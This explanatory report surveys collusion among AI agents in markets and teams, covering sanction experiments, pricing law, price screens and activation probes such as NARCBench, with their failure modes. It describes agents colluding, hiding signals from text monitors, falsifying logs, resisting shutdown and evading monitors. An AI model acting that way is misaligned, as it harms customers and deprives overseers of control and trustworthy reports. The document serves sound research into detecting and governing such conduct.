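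The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban. In the third, a program watched the firms' quantities for signs of collusion, and another program applied a published list of sanctions called a governance graph. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, then a temporary suspension. Two rounds of better conduct earned a credit that could reduce a fine. For a firm making 1,800, the smallest fine is 630, which on average outweighs the gain of 356 if the chance of a fine is above about 56%. For the largest fine, a chance of about 20% is enough.

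The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

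Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban made no reliable difference, and two firms running GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

The sanctions did not stop firms from trying to collude, however. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It took no action in only 9 of the 90 runs. The collusion score also measures much the same things the program watched for, namely how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping output low. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that, so the results do not show how much customers saved.

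The enforcer in the experiment also had unusually strong powers. It saw every quantity, took fines directly from profits, and faced firms that could not leave and return under new names. A company that governs all its own agents has these powers, and a strict marketplace might come close. The researchers acknowledge that real markets are more complicated and that firms could learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

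### Why rules still need well-behaved agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* itself contains the main reply to the institutional view. Tomašev and colleagues write that market rules work only if the individual agents have certain properties. Before an agent may enter the market, it should resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person tells it to, stay within its own restricted environment, and be aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its principal intends.

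A fine deters by making a breach unprofitable, so it has no effect on an agent that is following a hostile instruction hidden in a message. An agent that falsifies its log is less likely to be caught, so a larger penalty is needed to deter it. Suspension is useless against an agent that resists shutdown. The rules therefore depend on agents being honest with the monitor, which is hard to enforce because the monitor may not detect a lie.

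Good training also depends on the rules, and neither can replace the other. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful developers may lose business to careless ones. They suggest certifying safe agents so that customers will pay more for them. The written ban failed in the simulated markets, which is further evidence that telling agents to behave is not enough when they are also told to maximise profit.

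Another danger of central enforcement is that a powerful company or a group of agents might take control of the registry, the log or the power to suspend. Tomašev and colleagues regard this as an unresolved tension, since a market with no central body is harder to take over but also harder to police.

### What pricing law covers

Public authorities can impose penalties that a platform cannot, but only for conduct that the law prohibits. Since 1 January 2026, California's *AB 325* has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone else into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law covers all markets, while other bills focused on rental housing.

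The act defines a common pricing algorithm broadly. Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes the definition as covering any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points out that the data can be public, so two suppliers that use the same pricing agent to follow each other's published prices might meet the definition. But they break the law only if they also conspire or use coercion, so Mondaq doubts that the act reaches much further than the law it amended. Two agents that independently learn to avoid a price war would probably remain outside the act.

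AB 325 may have more effect on how cases begin, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Customers whose only evidence is that prices moved together may then get far enough in court to demand the companies' logs. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is an open question whether the easier standard will apply in federal courts.

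New York restricted pricing algorithms before California did, but a federal court has since blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting software (PYMNTS, *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate*, 2026). The constitutional objection to that law could complicate similar laws elsewhere.

The US Justice Department used existing competition law to sue RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train it on that data only once the data was at least 12 months old. A remedy like this would not affect agents that read public prices, as pricing software at German petrol stations can.

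### Official guidance and liability for contracts

Official guidance on agents mostly covers how companies should manage their own. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, so it carries no penalty of its own. Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government also leaves the choice of controls to companies and makes no policy recommendations. Neither document gives anyone the power to collect logs from several companies after a failure that involves all of them.

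Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A company therefore cannot get out of a purchase just because its agent made it without human review. The act leaves more room for dispute over mistakes.

After a technical fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the exchange had broken its contract by doing so. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the error, the judges asked what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule for the price it agreed to, and the person who configured it may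 not have foreseen the deal.

In the server purchase, the buyer whose agent missed the lowered spending limit would probably have to honour the deal, since the supplier could not have known about the change. The buyer might not have to if the supplier's agent had learned of the lower limit and hurried to close the deal, but the buyer would need the supplier's log to prove it.

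## How well do collusion detectors work?

Before a marketplace or a regulator can penalise collusion, someone has to detect it. The evidence can come from outcomes, from messages, or from the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Different parties hold each kind, and each can have an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Who can collect it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
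| Outcomes, such as prices or a team's lost reward | The marketplace or a competition authority | Shared costs, or agents that are bad at the task |
| Messages | Whoever runs the channel | Ordinary teamwork |
| A model's internal activity | Whoever runs the model | An instruction that the agent received but refused |

### Screening prices

Competition authorities already screen prices for signs of human cartels. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) distinguishes structural screens, which check whether a cartel would be easy to run in a given market, from behavioural screens, which check for signs that one is running.

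A common behavioural screen flags prices that vary unusually little. OECD (2013) explains that cartel members find it costly to renegotiate prices often, and that uniform prices make cheating easier to notice. Economists tested the screen on sales of frozen perch to military bases, where they knew suppliers had rigged their bids. Prices varied much less during the cartel than before or after it, and they followed costs less closely. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) lists several other studies with the same result.

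Suppose four suppliers quote $17,000, $17,600, $18,400 and $19,000 for the same servers. The standard deviation, which measures how far the quotes typically lie from their average, is about $760. Dividing it by the average gives the coefficient of variation, which is about 4.2%. If the suppliers collude and quote $18,900, $18,950, $19,050 and $19,100, the coefficient falls to about 0.4%. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) computes 12 measures of how offers are distributed, including this one, and most differ significantly between collusive and competitive periods.

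Honest suppliers can produce the same patterns. If all four buy the same hardware for $16,000 and compete hard, their quotes will cluster just above $16,000 and vary as little as a cartel's. If a shortage of memory chips then raises everyone's cost by $1,000, all four may independently raise their prices by $1,000 in the same week. The OECD therefore treats prices that move together as suspicious only if costs or demand do not explain the movement. An analyst can estimate the part of each price explained by costs and demand, subtract it, and check whether the rest moves together. Prices that stayed $1,000 higher after the shortage ended would be harder to explain.

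But a marketplace may not know its suppliers' costs. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) proposes a test that relies on product features instead. A colluding seller takes its partner's products into account when setting prices, much as if they were its own. The test checks whether prices fit this assumption better than they fit competition. In simulations, it still worked when some cost data were missing.

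AI agents make it harder to screen prices for collusion. Two agents that run similar models may react to the same news in the same way without colluding. Agents can also keep prices high without behaving like a human cartel. In some of the markets that Bichler and colleagues simulated, prices stayed above cost but kept moving, so a screen for steady prices could have missed those markets.

A marketplace also has to decide which conduct its detector should flag. The OECD lists tacit collusion among the causes of false positives because most countries do not prohibit it. If a marketplace's own terms forbid tacit collusion, flagging it would be correct.

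A screen for collusion can be useless if it flags too many cases. In 2006 South Korea's competition authority introduced a system that scored public contracts for signs of bid rigging. It gave so many contracts a high score that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. They finished improving it in 2018. By 2021 the system had helped them investigate and punish 16 cases, 13 of them in 2018 or later.

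*The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining several screens reduces false positives. It also argues that authorities in the European Union could use screens to trigger surprise inspections. This use is realistic because a screen gives a reason to look for evidence but rarely proves a breach. Many authorities keep their screens secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often the screens succeed.

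### Talking about collusion and acting on it

Within a team, a detector can measure the damage from collusion directly, because the team has a stated goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion by regret, the gap between the joint reward a team should have earned and the reward it did earn. If a team normally scores 100 but scores 85 once two members start colluding, the regret is 15.

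Incompetence could produce the same loss, so Nakamura and colleagues also check who bore it. An agent's own regret is the amount it could have gained by changing its choice while all the others kept theirs. If the two suspects each have a regret of 1 point and the other agents each have a regret of 5, the suspects have an advantage of 4. Separately, a language model reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

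In the main experiment, agents divided up programming tasks, and two of them had a private channel. The researchers tested 19 models with and without the channel. In a further version, the prompt told the two agents to maximise their own combined reward. The table shows how many models changed compared with having no private channel:

| | Advantage rose at all | Message rating rose by at least 1 point |
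|---|---|---|
| Private channel | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

With the channel alone, at least nine models gained an advantage without a large change in their messages, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call hidden collusion. But the advantage column counts any rise, however small, while the message column counts only large changes. Even if the channel had no effect, about half of the models would show a small rise in advantage by chance, and barely more than half (11 of 19) showed a rise.

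The average changes suggest the reverse pattern, in which agents talk about colluding but do not gain from it. The message rating rose by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage when the researchers gave it 50 test cases instead of 10, but they had chosen it for the larger test because its first results looked suspicious.

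Some agents also planned to collude but did it badly. Colluding agents based on the model Kimi K2 passed up better options even when they chose first.

The message ratings are uncertain too. A rise of half a point is small on a scale where 2 means coordination that "could be normal cooperation". On 36 transcripts, the rating model agreed with the human consensus about as well as another person did. But a private channel also gives two agents more room to communicate, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy.

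A detector that measures only the team's total reward can miss collusion. In a hospital version of the test, coalitions that included the agent controlling supplies usually gained an advantage while the hospital's total reward stayed near its normal level.

Regret is therefore most useful to a company that runs all the agents, can write down their common goal and has some idea which agents to suspect. A buyer and a supplier have no such common goal, and a marketplace that does not know what the servers are worth to each of them cannot calculate what either one lost.

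### What a probe measures

Messages may contain no sign of collusion. Agents can hide signals in ordinary text, so in principle they can always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation.

Researchers have therefore started to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They collect activations from agents known to be colluding and from honest ones, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Training gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for colluders and low for honest agents. This sum is then used as a suspicion score for new messages. A simple way to score a whole group is to use the highest score among its members.

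Recall is the share of collusive episodes that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging an episode, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive episode scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

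For example, suppose three collusive episodes score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest ones score 6, 3 and 2. The collusive episode scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs of one collusive and one honest episode, so the AUROC is 0.89. With a threshold of 6.5, the detector catches two of the three collusive episodes and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three but also flags one honest episode.

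### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

Detectors scored almost perfectly on NARCBench, a test that appeared in April 2026. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) had committees of four agents vote on 50 cases from fields such as medicine and finance. In half of the runs, they told two agents to push through a particular option and gave them a private channel in which to plan. Probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on these committees for all four open models tested. When the researchers applied the same probes to a card game in which the colluders passed hidden signals, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00.

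Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. With one of the larger models, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is uncertain because these tasks had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of almost 3%.

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on unprompted collusion. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the method. Reading the agents' explanations would hardly have helped, since only 2 of the 229 rounds contained any talk of colluding. The researchers acknowledge that some of the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

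### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In NARCBench's training runs, all the colluders had received an instruction to collude, and the honest agents had not. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, even if it could not tell whether an agent meant to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the instruction but refused to collude.

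The researchers reused the 50 NARCBench cases, with committees of three to eight agents running on the open model Qwen3-14B. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted. Refusers received the colluders' instruction word for word, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. A probe trained with the published NARCBench method could not separate refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing. The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

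A classifier with no access to the model, using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, distinguished colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when distinguishing colluders from refusers. A high score against ordinary honest agents is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found anything to do with collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it might have been detecting the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts. To check, they removed the instructions and private messages and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell to 0.75 on a separate code-review task, and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models.

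The test may exaggerate the drop, because the probe was never trained on colluders' messages without the instruction. But another comparison also suggests that the probe responds to the instruction itself. It flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option.

### Outcome leaks and silent colluders

A detector can also look better than it is if its input includes the result. NARCBench scored its committees after the vote, when successful colluders had already voted for their option. Mohsin and Rahman showed that a simple rule that only looks for such a vote, without using a model, reaches an AUROC of 0.99 but catches nothing before the vote. Language models that read the conversation dropped from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote. A marketplace needs this earlier judgement to stop a harmful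 deal. Tests should also count failed attempts, which made up 588 of the 1,000 attempts in this study.

Comparisons between probes and text monitors can also mislead because the two use different evidence. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. To find out how much any reader could learn from the public conversation, the researchers labelled the position each agent took in every round and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the better probe. Most of that gap exists because the conversation contained so little evidence. The probe had an unfair advantage because it used activations that the secret instruction had shaped.

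Text can also be the better source. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to another team's recordings of uninstructed collusion, it did no better than guessing. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

### Evidence that the decision is partly readable

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that described the scheme and left the choice to them. They then trained a probe to separate agents that joined from agents that refused. The instruction cannot help this probe, because both groups received it. The table compares its AUROC with that of the better probe from the earlier tests:

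| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed agents | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 suggests that activations carry some information about the decision. That figure depends on a strict definition of joining, under which an agent had to both agree in private and vote for the scheme. When joining was defined by votes alone, the figure was 0.62, hardly better than the other probe's.

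The free-choice probe is still a weak alarm. It caught 19% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Training it on more kinds of honest agents raised the detection rate to 45%, but adding more examples of agents that joined in collusion did not help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, so it seems to detect private agreement more than intent to deceive.

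In a further test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model, so no prompt mentioned collusion. These agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents trained on honest replies never did. The probe trained on instructed agents separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and did almost as well on messages written before any colluder had argued for the option in public.

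So the probes can respond to something other than an instruction. That may be the goal of colluding, or a trace that the colluders' writing style left in the model. The old alarm threshold also stopped working, because it flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms at its threshold but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

When the researchers edited the model's activations to erase the pattern that the probe detects, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random pattern made no such difference. Adding the pattern to agents that had refused to collude did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent has not refused, and that the decision to act contributes less to the signal.

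### Why most alarms would be false

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but honest episodes probably far outnumber collusive ones. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is collusive and a marketplace checks 100,000 episodes with the best free-choice probe. Of the 100 collusive episodes, the probe catches 45. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms are correct, or about 4%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

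*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of episodes that are collusive, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

A stricter threshold helps, but most alarms would still be false. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe catches 24% of collusion attempts. In the marketplace, it would raise 24 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 19% of alarms would be correct, and it would miss 76 of the 100 collusive episodes. Punishing suppliers based on these alarms would mostly hurt honest ones.

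The same probe is far more useful where collusion is already likely. Suppose a price screen has narrowed the search to markets where one episode in ten is collusive. If the probe works as well there as in the laboratory, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 9 false ones in 1,000 episodes, so about 83% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would then be a good reason for a person to examine the records.

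Detectors can also combine evidence over time, as Rose and colleagues recommend. Suppose each group takes part in ten episodes, one group in 1,000 always colludes, and the marketplace investigates a group only after three alarms. If the errors in different episodes were independent, the marketplace would catch 90% of colluding groups, and about 89% of its investigations would be justified. In practice, errors tend to repeat. A team that legitimately coordinates in private could trigger the probe every time, so waiting for three alarms would not protect it from investigation.

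### Where such a detector is still useful

A company that can read its agent's prompt does not need a probe to find an instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman see more use for a probe when the company cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker has hijacked the agent, an incoming message contains hidden commands, or the agent picked up a goal in training. The probe may still flag an agent that has refused the instruction. That flag is useful if the company wants to know about the attack, but it does not justify punishing the agent's owner.

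The company would have to reset the threshold for each new task, which requires only honest examples from that task. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on committees produced 2.5% on code reviews, and one set on code reviews produced 4% on committees. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when the agents knew about the monitor, and to 55% when colluders had instructions to avoid it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall, but none of the agents in this study had been trained to defeat the probe.

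Access to activations is a bigger obstacle when the agents belong to different companies. A probe needs the activations of every agent it checks. A2A does not expose them, and companies that rent a closed model usually cannot see them either. A marketplace could therefore screen prices and read messages itself, but it would need the suppliers or their model providers to run the probe.
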